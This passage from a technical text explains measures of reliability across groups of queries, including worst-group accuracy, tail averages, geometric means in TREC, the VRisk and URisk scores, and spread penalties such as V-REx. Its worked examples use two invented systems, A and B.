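Yang and colleagues point out that when the groups are demographic, raising the worst-group score is the same goal as *minimax fairness*, which means minimizing the largest group error. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) traces the idea back at least to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how well the worst-off do.

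Another common approach to fairness is to reduce the gap between the best and worst groups. The gap is 48 points for A and 15 for B. A system that scored 60% on every group would have no gap but would do worse than B on all of them.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show that this problem is general. Suppose one available model has the same error rate e on every group. The minimax model's highest group error rate is as low as possible, so its error rate is at most e on every group. Forcing the errors to be equal may therefore add errors on the easier groups with no benefit to the hardest one. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families involved are disadvantaged, so making the predictions worse for some of them would not help correct an injustice.

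The minimax rule ignores every group except the worst, so a system that scored 78% on all four groups would tie with B, even though B does better on three of them. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst groups, then the third-worst, and so on. Diana and colleagues also consider limiting every group's error and choosing the model with the best average among those that meet the limit. This rule selects B if every group must score at least 75%, and A if the minimum is 45%.

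A low worst-group score doesn't always mean that a system could do better. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that comparing groups by their raw errors is informative only if the best achievable result is the same for each. For example, if a hospital has run fewer tests on some patients, a model can't predict their outcomes as well.

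### Group-balanced accuracy

Group-balanced accuracy is the average for one particular mix of groups, so it can never be lower than worst-group accuracy. With group-balanced accuracy, unlike the worst-group score, a gain on an easy group can make up for a loss on a hard one.

The difference can reverse a ranking. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports how 16 reasoning models did on about 10,600 text problems of 12 types, from routine calculations to moral and political dilemmas. The table shows four of these models alongside systems A and B.

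| System | Average | Group-balanced | Worst group | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 92.3% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| B (invented) | 90.8% | 86.8% | 78.0% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 80.9% | 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 63.8% | 68.4% | 44.8% | 45.1 |
| s1.1-32B | 62.8% | 60.6% | 49.5% | 18.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 53.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 60.3 |

Olmo-3-32B beats s1.1-32B on both kinds of average and on 10 of the 12 problem types, but s1.1-32B has the higher worst-group score. Olmo-3-32B does worst on logic puzzles, while s1.1-32B does worst on problems that require applying rules. There were only 67 logic puzzles, and Olmo-3-32B would have had the higher worst-group score too if it had answered four more of them correctly.

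R1-Qwen-7B's average hides its weaknesses because 57% of the problems are routine calculations, on which it scored 61.7%. It solved only 6 of the 84 problems that asked for a diagnosis and a solution. Group-balanced accuracy, by contrast, is sensitive to small groups. There were only six creative tasks, so getting one more right raises a model's group-balanced score by about 1.4 points.

### An adversary who chooses each query

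Worst-group accuracy allows for the least favourable choice of group, but the queries are still an ordinary sample from that group. An adversary who can pick individual queries is far more dangerous, because they need only one query that the system gets wrong and can send it repeatedly. In the test of 1,000 queries, A made 77 mistakes and B made 92, so this adversary could reduce either system's accuracy to 0% if the systems repeat their mistakes.

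Tests of adversarial robustness usually give the adversary less freedom, such as letting it alter each query only within set limits. A system gets credit for a query only if it answers correctly under every permitted alteration. Suppose an adversary can add either of two irrelevant sentences to each of 50 questions. B answers 39 correctly with one sentence and 39 with the other, so it scores 78% on both versions. But if the 11 questions it misses are different each time, the adversary can make it fail on 22, which leaves an adversarial accuracy of 28 out of 50, or 56%. Adversarial accuracy takes the lowest result for each query before averaging, while worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group averages.

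Jo and colleagues combine the two in their training method. They alter the numbers the model uses to represent each image, within a fixed limit, in a direction that increases the model's error. They then give more weight to the groups with the largest errors. They prove that the worst error under these alterations is at least as large as the worst error from any change in the mix of groups combined with changes inside the groups up to the same limit. An adversarial test within each group can therefore give a cautious estimate of the harm from changes inside it, but only for changes no larger than the test allows.

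## Measures between the average and the worst group

Most real changes in the mix of queries stop short of a complete switch to the weakest group, which is the case worst-group accuracy allows for. Average accuracy assumes no change. Several measures suit partial changes better because they give extra weight to weak results without depending on a single group.

### The tail average

The *tail average* is the mean result over a stated fraction of queries, those with the worst results. It comes from finance, where analysts call it conditional value at risk (CVaR) and use it to measure a portfolio's average loss in its worst outcomes.

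To find the tail average for the worst 10% of queries from group scores, start with the weakest group and add the next weakest until they make up 10% of the test. For systems A and B, queries with irrelevant information supply the first 5%, and half of the three-step queries supply the rest:

A: (0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 80) / 0.10 = 65%

B: (0.05 × 78 + 0.05 × 86) / 0.10 = 82%

| Worst fraction of queries | A | B |
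|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 82.0% |
| 20% | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| 50% | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

When the fraction is 100%, the tail average is the ordinary average. It falls as the fraction shrinks, and at 5% it equals the worst-group score, because only the weakest group is left. The two systems tie when the fraction is 70%, and B scores higher at any smaller fraction.

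For a fraction α, the tail average is also the lowest average that a future mix of queries can produce, provided no group's share grows to more than 1/α times its share of the test. With α at 10%, shares can grow up to tenfold, so queries with irrelevant information can rise from 5% to 50%. A's worst mix is then half these queries and half three-step queries, which again gives 65%.

This calculation uses group accuracies rather than the results of individual queries, which matters when each answer is either right or wrong. A missed 77 of the 1,000 queries, so its worst 100 are those 77 and 23 that it got right, an accuracy of 23%. B missed 92, so it scores 8% on its worst 100. A tail average over individual queries therefore only repeats the ranking by average accuracy, and doesn't show which kinds of query the system handles badly. To be useful, it needs an estimate of how likely the system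 is to fail on each kind.

### Finding weak queries without naming groups

Group accuracies provide such an estimate, but somebody has to choose the groups first. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid this by considering every possible group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. They ask how high the average loss could be in any of them. (Loss is a penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better.)

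The user of the method still chooses which attributes may define a group, such as a query's number of steps, length or topic. The attributes can be continuous or categorical, and the method covers any combination of them. This is useful because weaknesses often occur at particular combinations of attributes. In one of Li and colleagues' datasets, errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

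Let μ(Z) be the expected loss for queries with attributes Z. The worst group of size α consists of the queries with the highest μ(Z), so its average loss is the tail average of μ(Z). Nobody can observe μ(Z) directly, because each query shows only one result. The method therefore estimates it in two stages:

1. Split the test queries into two halves. On the first half, train a separate model to predict the system's loss from the attributes.
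2. Use that model to predict the loss on each query in the second half, and average the worst fraction of those predictions.

The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate is the mean of the two results, a procedure called cross-fitting. If both stages used the same queries, a flexible model could memorise which ones the system had missed. For system A, it would pick out the 77 failures and return something close to the misleading 23%. A model fitted to one half can find failures in the other only through patterns that carry over to new queries. Because the halves swap roles, every query still contributes to both stages.

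The 2024 version of the method also corrects for errors in the predictions. Suppose the predictor gives an average loss of 0.40 for the queries it ranks worst, but their actual average is 0.32. The correction lowers the estimate by 0.08, bringing it close to the actual loss on those queries. A poor predictor can therefore make a system look safer than it is. If it ranked queries at random, for example, the estimate would be close to the ordinary average.

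The measure is harder to estimate for smaller fractions. In the 2021 version by Li, Namkoong and Xia, the error bound is proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction, so halving the fraction doubles the bound. They conjecture that this difficulty is fundamental. They also say the measure can be too cautious, because it allows for groups that may never occur together in practice.

One can also set a required accuracy and find the smallest fraction at which the tail average meets it. Suppose a company requires 80%. Using the four group scores, B's tail average reaches 80% at a fraction of about 6.7%, and A's at 27.5%. B would therefore meet the requirement on any combination of the four groups that makes up at least 6.7% of the test, whereas A could fall below 80% on a combination that makes up more than a quarter of it.

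Li and colleagues first tried the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. They used data on 4,788 patients and let any recorded feature define a group. A simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives, even on the worst 5% of patients, which supports using the model that doctors can most easily understand. However, every model's loss on that 5% was up to six times its average loss.

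Their second experiment tests more directly whether the tail average predicts how models perform after a shift. Four models classified satellite images by land use, such as airport or school. Li and colleagues calculated tail averages on images taken up to 2013, then compared the models on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–18 | Loss in Africa, 2016–18 |
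|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

On the older images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the best tail averages, and its lead grew as the tail fraction shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT also did best on the later images, both overall and in Africa, where all four models were weakest. Someone choosing by the tail average would therefore have picked the best model for the later images without any data from that period.

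The result is encouraging, but it concerns only four models, and part of the difference in loss may come from an adjustment the researchers made. They changed the confidence of CLIP WiSE-FT's predictions until its average loss matched that of DenseNet ERM. A less confident model has a lower loss when it is badly wrong, so the adjustment would improve the tail average without making the model better at recognising images. This would explain why CLIP WiSE-FT's loss in Africa was only slightly above its earlier average, although its accuracy was 23 points lower. The adjustment does not affect its five-point lead in accuracy over the next-best model in Africa.

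The results also depended on the choice of attributes. When Li and colleagues added the correct land-use category to the attributes, every model's tail results became much worse, because some categories are much harder to recognise than others. The method doesn't require users to name groups, but it cannot find a weakness that depends on an unrecorded attribute.

### Percentiles and worst regions

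A percentile is a simpler way to describe performance at the low end. The 10th percentile of accuracy across users is the accuracy that a tenth of users fall at or below. Koh and colleagues used it in WILDS for a task in which a model reads an Amazon review and predicts its star rating. They tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on at least 75 reviews from each of 1,334 reviewers who were not in its training data.

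Average accuracy was 71.9%, but the 10th percentile across reviewers was 53.8%, and accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. If the model had been equally accurate for every reviewer, chance alone would still have lowered the 10th percentile to about 65.4%. Chance therefore accounts for roughly 6.5 points of the 18-point gap, and the other 11.6 points suggest real differences between reviewers. The single lowest score would depend much more on luck than the 10th percentile does, because there are so many reviewers and so few reviews from each.

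A percentile does not reflect how bad the results below it are. If we rank the queries for systems A and B by their group's accuracy, the 10th percentile falls among the three-step queries, which gives 80% for A and 86% for B. If A's accuracy on queries with irrelevant information fell from 50% to zero, its 10th percentile would still be 80%, but its tail average for the worst 10% would drop from 65% to 40%.

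Koh and colleagues chose a different measure for other tasks in WILDS, depending on which failures matter most:

- For satellite images of land use, they reported accuracy in the worst of five world regions. The data contained far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, and they wanted models to be useful in both. Years did not get the same treatment. The score averages over all the test years within a region.
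- For identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, they gave every species equal weight, because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor.
- For detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, they used plain average accuracy, since the aim was to work well at that hospital.
- For completing computer code, they counted only the names of classes and methods, which are what programmers most often ask such tools to suggest.

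Estimating wealth from satellite images shows why one measure would not suit every task. Koh and colleagues compared a model's estimates with household surveys in African countries that were not in the training data. The correlation was 0.78 over all places, but only 0.59 among urban places and 0.46 among rural ones. The overall correlation was higher because urban places are usually wealthier, so a model can do well just by distinguishing urban places from rural ones. An aid agency choosing between villages needs the rural figure. The benchmark therefore used the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

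### The geometric mean in search

Researchers who test search engines were working on the same problem two decades ago. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has teams search the same documents for the same topics, which are written descriptions of what somebody wants to find. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2004) introduced a competition to make search more consistent by focusing on the topics with the worst results. The reasoning was that a person whose search fails gains nothing from the engine's success with other people's searches.

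TREC's usual score for a topic is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when relevant documents appear near the top of the results. A system's overall score is the mean over all topics. The Robust Track added two measures of failure. One was the share of topics with no relevant document in the first ten results. The other, called "area", combined a series of tail averages: the mean score on a system's worst topic, on its worst two topics, and so on up to its worst quarter.

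In *The Thirteenth Text REtrieval Conference, TREC 2004*, Voorhees and Buckland report how systems did on 249 topics the following year. The table shows four of the entries that used only the topics' titles.

| Team | Mean average precision | Topics with nothing relevant in the first ten | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fondazione Ugo Bordoni | 0.309 | 12% | 0.021 |
| University of Illinois at Chicago | 0.309 | 5% | 0.028 |
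| Virginia Tech | 0.282 | 19% | 0.008 |
| IBM Haifa | 0.258 | 10% | 0.017 |

The first two teams had the same mean, but the Chicago system failed completely on fewer than half as many topics as the other team's. Virginia Tech had a higher mean than IBM but nearly twice as many complete failures.

Both new measures were less reliable than mean average precision for comparing systems, because they used little of the available information. With 50 topics, the usual size of a TREC test, mean average precision put two systems in the wrong order 2.4% of the time, compared with 10.6% for area and 14.1% for the share of complete failures. With 124 topics, the rates fell to 0.3%, 4.7% and 7.6%. But the worst quarter of the larger test contained 31 topics, so the area measure was no longer focused on the very worst.

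The Robust Retrieval Track's organisers wanted a score that used every topic but gave weak ones more influence. Voorhees (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, proposed the geometric mean of the topic scores and reported that it seemed to emphasise weak topics suitably while being more stable for the same number of topics.

To calculate a geometric mean of n scores, multiply them together and take the nth root. For the four groups in the test of A and B:

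A: (98 × 92 × 80 × 50)^(1/4) = 77.5%

B: (93 × 90 × 86 × 78)^(1/4) = 86.6%

The ordinary means of these group scores are 80.0% and 86.75%, so the geometric mean is 2.5 points lower for A and almost the same for B. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so doubling one topic's score from 0.02 to 0.04 raises it as much as doubling another's from 0.4 to 0.8. For system A, raising the weakest group from 50% to 55% adds 1.9 points to the geometric mean, while raising two-step queries from 92% to 97% adds only 1.0. Either change adds 1.25 points to the ordinary mean.

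Because of the same property, a single zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other scores are. The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small positive number, but the choice of number affects the result. If A got every query with irrelevant information wrong, its geometric mean would be 29.1% with a replacement value of 1%, and 16.4% with 0.1%. Very low scores cause a milder version of this problem, because a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a doubling even though no user would notice it.

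In 2005, the track made the geometric mean its main measure. In NIST's *Robust track results*, a University of Massachusetts entry that used only the topics' titles scored 0.332 on the ordinary mean and 0.206 on the geometric mean. Another entry from the university, which used only the longer descriptions, scored 0.200 and 0.102. The second entry was 40% lower on the ordinary mean but 51% lower on the geometric mean, so its losses were proportionally larger on topics with low scores.

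### Different users behind the same query

The Robust Track compared topics, but even for a single query, a search engine can serve some users badly. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car or the animal. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) applies the tail average to these possible meanings, called intents.

For each intent, Takehi and colleagues measure how far a list of results falls short of the best possible list for that intent. Their score, VRisk, is the average shortfall over the worst fraction β of intents, weighted by how many users have each one. Lower is better. When β is 1, VRisk is the average shortfall over all users, and as β approaches zero it becomes the shortfall for the worst-served intent. They prefer an adjustable fraction to the worst case because an intent that one user in a million has should not determine everybody's results.

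Suppose that 51% of users want the car and 49% want the animal, and that the engine can show two results. Two pages about cars give an average relevance of 0.51 and one page about each gives 0.50, so an engine that maximises the average shows only car pages. With β at 10%, VRisk is 1 for that list, because users who want the animal get nothing. The mixed list lowers average relevance by 0.01 but halves VRisk to 0.5, because both kinds of user get half of what they could have had.

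Search researchers had already developed scores intended to reward variety. Many of these average a list's value over the intents. Takehi and colleagues prove that for simple measures such as average relevance, this gives the same number as ignoring intents, because the order of the two averages makes no difference. Similarly, averaging group scores weighted by each group's share of the queries gives the average over all queries.

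They also built a program that adds results one at a time, each time choosing the document that lowers VRisk most. They tested it on two collections of ambiguous searches and on film ratings, treating genres as intents. In the best case, it reduced VRisk by 33% compared with ranking by relevance alone, and lowered average relevance by 2%. With β at 5%, VRisk typically fell by 20–30% and average relevance by 3–5%. The small loss in average relevance is more informative than the drop in VRisk, since the program was designed to lower VRisk.

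The method requires knowing how common each intent is, which search engines can only estimate. When Takehi and colleagues added random errors to these proportions, VRisk rose for every method they tested, but their program still had the lowest. They also assume that each user has exactly one intent, which excludes users who want to compare several kinds of result.

Measuring the shortfall from the best possible list has an advantage over raw accuracy. If there are no good pages about an intent, the engine isn't penalised for failing to find any. (Takehi and colleagues can also measure the shortfall from an existing system's results, an approach that the next section covers.)

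### What each measure assumes about the future mix

For systems A and B, the choice of measure amounts to a choice about which changes in the mix to prepare for.

| Measure | A | B | Assumption about the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 92.3% | 90.8% | Stays as it was in the test |
| Tail average, worst 25% | 78.8% | 86.0% | No group's share more than quadruples |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 65.0% | 82.0% | No group's share grows more than tenfold |
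| 10th percentile | 80.0% | 86.0% | No particular change; at least 90% of test queries are in groups with this score or higher |
| Geometric mean of groups | 77.5% | 86.6% | No fixed mix; weaker groups count for more |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50.0% | 78.0% | May consist of any one group |

The tail average is the measure most clearly linked to a forecast of how the mix of queries will change. A company that expects no group's share to more than quadruple can average over the worst 25% of queries. If it can set a separate limit for each group, it can use those limits instead. VRisk involves a similar assumption about users, with β limiting how much more common an intent may become.

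The geometric mean is harder to connect to any forecast, because the weight it gives a group depends on the system's own results. For small improvements, it acts like an average in which queries with irrelevant information make up 37% of the total for A but 28% for B, whose weakest group is closer to the others. The geometric mean is therefore a reasonable way to encourage improvements on weak groups when nobody knows how the mix will change, but a poor estimate of what users will experience.

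All of these measures take the system's accuracy on each kind of query as fixed, but it can change when the documents change. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2006) reports that the track, in its last year, took 50 topics that had been difficult in one document collection and tested them on another. Their relative difficulty changed. An engine that moves to a new collection may therefore have a different set of weak topics, and a tail average from the old collection could give extra weight to the wrong ones.

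## Standard deviation across groups and scores that penalise it

One can subtract a penalty from the average accuracy based on how much the group accuracies differ, instead of giving extra weight to weak groups. The usual measure of these differences is the standard deviation of the group accuracies, which is zero when they are all equal and grows as they move apart.

### Calculating the spread

If every group counts equally, the spread across k groups is

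spread = √( ((a₁ − m)² + … + (aₖ − m)²) / k )

where m is the group-balanced accuracy. For system A, m is 80%, and the four groups lie 18, 12, 0 and −30 points from it. The spread is therefore √((324 + 144 + 0 + 900) / 4), or 18.5 points.

The alternative is to weight each group by its share of the test and measure distances from the average accuracy, μ:

spread = √( s₁(a₁ − μ)² + … + sₖ(aₖ − μ)² )

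This gives A a spread of only 11.1 points, because 60% of the queries are in a group whose score is 5.7 points from the average.

The combined score is the average accuracy minus λ points for each point of spread. When λ is zero, A leads B by 1.5 points. As λ rises, A loses its lead because its spread is larger.

| Weighting of groups | Spread of A | Spread of B | λ at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
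| Equal | 18.5 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| By share of the test | 11.1 | 3.7 | 0.20 |

At λ = 0.15, B therefore ranks first if the groups are weighted equally, but A ranks first if they are weighted by share. Both rows use the average at the test mix. Programs that divide by k − 1 instead of k give equal-weight spreads of 21.4 and 6.5, which moves the tie between A and B to λ = 0.10. A published spread is hard to interpret without its formula.

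As with the tail average, the calculation has to use groups, not individual queries. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong results is √(μ(1 − μ)), or 26.7 points for A and 28.9 for B, which would make A look like the steadier system. (The same formulas can measure spread between repeated runs or rewordings of a question, and part of any measured spread is due to chance. Later sections deal with both.)

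### When a smaller spread is no improvement

Like the gap between the best and worst groups, spread can't measure reliability on its own, because it is zero for a system that gets every query wrong. Adding the average to the score only partly solves this problem.

Suppose a system scores 90% on one-step, two-step and three-step queries and 100% on queries with irrelevant information. Its average is 90.5% and its equal-weight spread is 4.3 points, so with λ at 0.2 its penalised score is 89.6. If the developer made the system worse on the last group, so that it scored 90% on everything, its penalised score would rise to 90.0, because the formula penalises spread even when it comes from an unusually good group.

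This is *levelling down*, which makes groups more equal by making the better-served ones worse, with no gain to the others. In this example it raises the score once λ exceeds about 0.12 with equal weights, or 0.23 with weights by share. The threshold is low because the well-served group is small, so lowering its accuracy reduces average accuracy only slightly. Bringing all of B's groups down to 78% would raise the score only if λ were above 2.3 with equal weights, or 3.5 with weights by share. Replacing A with B is not levelling down, even though accuracy on one-step queries falls from 98% to 93%, because two other groups gain.

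Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in research on fair classifiers. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can first reclassify some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". This finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, and at some point there are too many. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as "low risk", which leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

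Developers can produce this result without intending to, because an equality measure doesn't specify the level at which groups should be equal. Their software searches for the most accurate classifier that meets the equality requirement. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some. The most accurate solution is therefore usually to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they are equal.

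Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, after allowing more complex models. They enforced three equality measures in turn on a standard dataset, and each time the figure improved for the disadvantaged group and worsened for the advantaged one. The loss to one group might have been necessary for the other's gain, so this alone did not show levelling down. They therefore tried requiring a minimum rate of favourable decisions for every group instead. Raising the minimum brought women's rate up to men's without lowering men's. This reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did, which suggests that the usual method had preserved accuracy by harming the advantaged group.

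A single equality figure can hide all this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Before correction, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for low-income borrowers as for the comparison group. The correction brought that ratio to 0.97, close to equality, but the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile. The comparison group's rate had been at most 36%, since 2.8 times any higher rate would exceed 100%, so the correction made that group worse off.

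One reply is that equality measures can be useful even if equality is not good in itself. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats them as a way to check for structural injustice between groups, while conceding that enforcing them may cause levelling down. For example, a large gap in scores between speakers of two dialects may reveal that a developer neglected one of the dialects. Checking only that both groups reach a respectable minimum score would miss this. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this diagnostic use but object to choosing which model to release by its equality score.

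They also accept that levelling down can be justified when groups compete for a scarce good, or as temporary pressure for change. For example, officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. But scarcity rarely justifies making a reasoning system worse for some users, because an accurate answer for one user takes nothing from another. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) adds that the cause of a disparity matters, and that equal rates are inappropriate when groups differ for legitimate reasons.

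Combining an equality measure with a minimum for each group can largely reconcile the two sides. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a suitable baseline for each group prevents levelling down of the better-off group. For a system update, the baseline could be each group's current accuracy. The developer would then reject any update that lowered a group's accuracy and, among the rest, prefer the one with the smallest spread. This strict rule would rule out replacing A with B.

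### Why spread predicts the effect of a new mix

If the mix of queries changes slightly, the lowest average that a system can fall to is exactly its present average minus a multiple of its spread.

The result needs a measure of how far a new mix, with shares q₁ to qₖ, lies from the test mix. The chi-square distance is

distance = (q₁ − s₁)²/s₁ + … + (qₖ − sₖ)²/sₖ

Dividing by the old share gives a change more weight when the group is small. Moving 5% of all queries from the one-step group to the two-step group gives a distance of 0.014. Moving them instead to the group with irrelevant information, which doubles that group's size, gives 0.054.

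Now suppose the distance can be at most r. The lowest possible average follows in four steps:

1. Write each new share as the old one multiplied by 1 + tᵢ. The distance becomes the sum of sᵢtᵢ², and the sum of sᵢtᵢ is zero because both sets of shares add up to one.
2. The new average is then μ plus the sum of sᵢtᵢ(aᵢ − μ).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, this sum cannot be lower than −√r times the spread weighted by share.
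4. It reaches that limit when tᵢ = −√r × (aᵢ − μ) / spread, so each group grows or shrinks in proportion to how far it lies below or above the average.

The lowest average is therefore

μ − √r × spread

which is the combined score from before, with λ equal to √r. In terms of loss, the worst expected loss is the mean loss plus the same multiple of its standard deviation.

When λ is 0.2, A's worst mix contains 53.9% one-step queries, 25.1% two-step, 12.2% three-step and 8.8% with irrelevant information. A averages 90.1% on this mix and B averages 90.1% on its own worst mix, so the two systems tie at this penalty. A company that expects its query mix to change more than this should prefer B, and one that expects less change should prefer A.

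Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derived the formula for a sample of n examples, each with a share of 1/n. They define the distance with an extra factor of one half, so a distance of ρ/n gives a multiple of √(2ρ/n). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, omits this factor and gets √r, as here. Duchi and Namkoong wanted to protect a model against chance variation in a small training sample, not against new users. Minimising the mean plus the standard deviation directly is often intractable, but minimising the worst case is manageable for many common kinds of model. In their experiments, minimising the worst case improved results on rare classes and made results on common ones slightly worse.

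The formula is exact only if no share in the worst mix is negative, so every group's accuracy must be at most 1/λ standard deviations above the average. This condition holds for λ up to about 1.95 for A and up to 1.67 for B. Above those values, the formula gives a score that is too low. With λ at 5, it gives A a score of 36.6%, although no mix of these groups can take A below 50%. For losses within a range of width M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the formula overstates the worst expected loss by at most 2Mρ/n.

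The same condition explains why a group's high score can count against the system. When the spread is weighted by share, a small improvement in one group changes the combined score in proportion to that group's share of the worst mix. If the formula gives the group a negative share, improving it lowers the combined score. For the system that scored 90% on three groups and 100% on the fourth, the fourth group's share turns negative when λ passes 0.23, which is also where levelling down starts to raise the combined score. Keeping λ below the limit prevents slight levelling down from being rewarded.

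The standard deviation is the right measure only for some kinds of change. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) work out, for several kinds of small change, which measure of spread determines the harm. The table applies some of their results to A and B, in percentage points of average accuracy.

| Permitted change | Measure of spread | Largest drop for A | Largest drop for B |
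|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square distance of up to 0.0001 | Standard deviation by share | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1% of all queries move between groups | Best group minus worst | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Queries from one group replace a random 1% | Average minus worst group | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Queries from the weakest tenth of the test replace a random 1% | Average minus tail average | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| No group's share grows by more than a hundredth of itself | Best group minus average | 0.06 | 0.02 |

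The last row depends on the best group because the other groups can all grow only slightly, and the best one shrinks as they do. B is safer than A in every row, but Gotoh and colleagues warn that reducing one measure of spread can increase another. A company that expects one new customer to send a single kind of query should look at the gap between the average and the worst group rather than the standard deviation.

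### Penalising spread during training

Developers can also use spread to train a system. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a method called V-REx for training data that come from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. It minimises

R₁ + … + Rₘ + β × variance of (R₁, …, Rₘ)

where R is the model's average loss in each environment and β sets the penalty. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

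The main example uses images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour predicts the answer correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Shape alone allows at most 75% accuracy in all three environments.

Comparing two rules, with their error rates as losses, shows how the penalty works. A rule based on colour has errors of 20% and 10% in the two training groups, and a rule based on shape has an error of 25% in both. Ordinary training selects the colour rule because its total error is 0.30, compared with 0.50 for shape. Training for the worst group also selects colour, because its highest error is 20% rather than 25%. But the colour rule's errors have a variance of 0.0025 and the shape rule's have none, so V-REx selects shape once β exceeds 80.

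| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst group | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |

V-REx lowered the model's accuracy in both training environments, as levelling down would, but this helped in the test because the extra training accuracy came from a shortcut that failed there. An unusually good result in one group can therefore be a sign of a shortcut, although the spread alone is not enough to distinguish a shortcut from real skill.

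The test environment is also more extreme than any mix of the training environments, in which colour would be between 80% and 90% reliable. Reaching 10% requires weighting the first environment by 8 and the second by −7 (8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10). The negative weight describes a trend continuing beyond the training data, although a real mix of queries cannot contain negative shares. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance with the standard deviation and shows that the penalty then corresponds to a worst case over weights that may be negative. The formula that was too pessimistic for a new mix of known groups can therefore suit groups that lie beyond them.

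The evidence that V-REx works outside such constructed examples is weak. Some of the digit results used settings tuned on the test data, which a developer would not have in practice. Krueger and colleagues tried V-REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a collection of tests for new environments, and chose the settings using only the training environments. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, V-REx scored 52.1% and ordinary training 52.0%. Choosing settings by accuracy in the training environments probably favours models that use colour, which would cancel the benefit of the penalty. On the other three datasets, the differences ranged from −0.8 to +0.5 points.

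V-REx also did poorly on artificial tasks in which some examples were inherently noisier than others. Its penalty treats high loss the same way whether the model has learned too little or the question has no predictable answer. If one environment is full of ambiguous questions, the only way to equalise the losses may be to make the model equally bad at clear questions.

### Gains and losses against an existing system

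Search researchers penalise uneven performance differently, by comparing a new system with an existing one on each topic and counting losses more heavily than gains. This avoids the main faults of spread, because doing unusually well on a topic counts as a gain and doing worse than the existing system on any topic counts as a loss.

The idea grew out of work on query expansion, in which a search engine adds related terms to what the user typed. Expansion usually improves the average result but makes some searches much worse. Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Accounting for Stability of Retrieval Algorithms using Risk-Reward Curves*, proposed plotting these two effects against each other as the weight given to the added terms goes from none to all. The vertical axis shows the gain in mean average precision, and the horizontal axis shows how many relevant documents the engine lost on the searches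 that expansion made worse.

In one of Collins-Thompson's tests, two methods both improved mean average precision by about 33% at the middle setting, but one of them lost far fewer relevant documents. Its curve was also higher at every level of risk, so it was the better choice. When two curves cross, the choice depends on how much risk a company would accept. Searches with many relevant documents weigh more heavily in the count of lost documents, and they may not be the searches that matter most to users.

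A score called URisk reduces the comparison to one number:

URisk = (total gains − (1 + α) × total losses) / number of topics

Here α is the extra penalty for losses, not the tail fraction from the previous section. Researchers typically set it to 1, 5 or 10. When α is zero, URisk is the difference between the two systems' average scores.

Suppose the four groups are topics and a company that uses A is considering switching to B. B scores 6 and 28 points higher than A on two topics and 5 and 2 points lower on the other two, so the gains total 34 points and the losses 7.

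| α | B replaces A | A replaces B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.75 | −6.75 |
| 1 | 5.0 | −15.25 |
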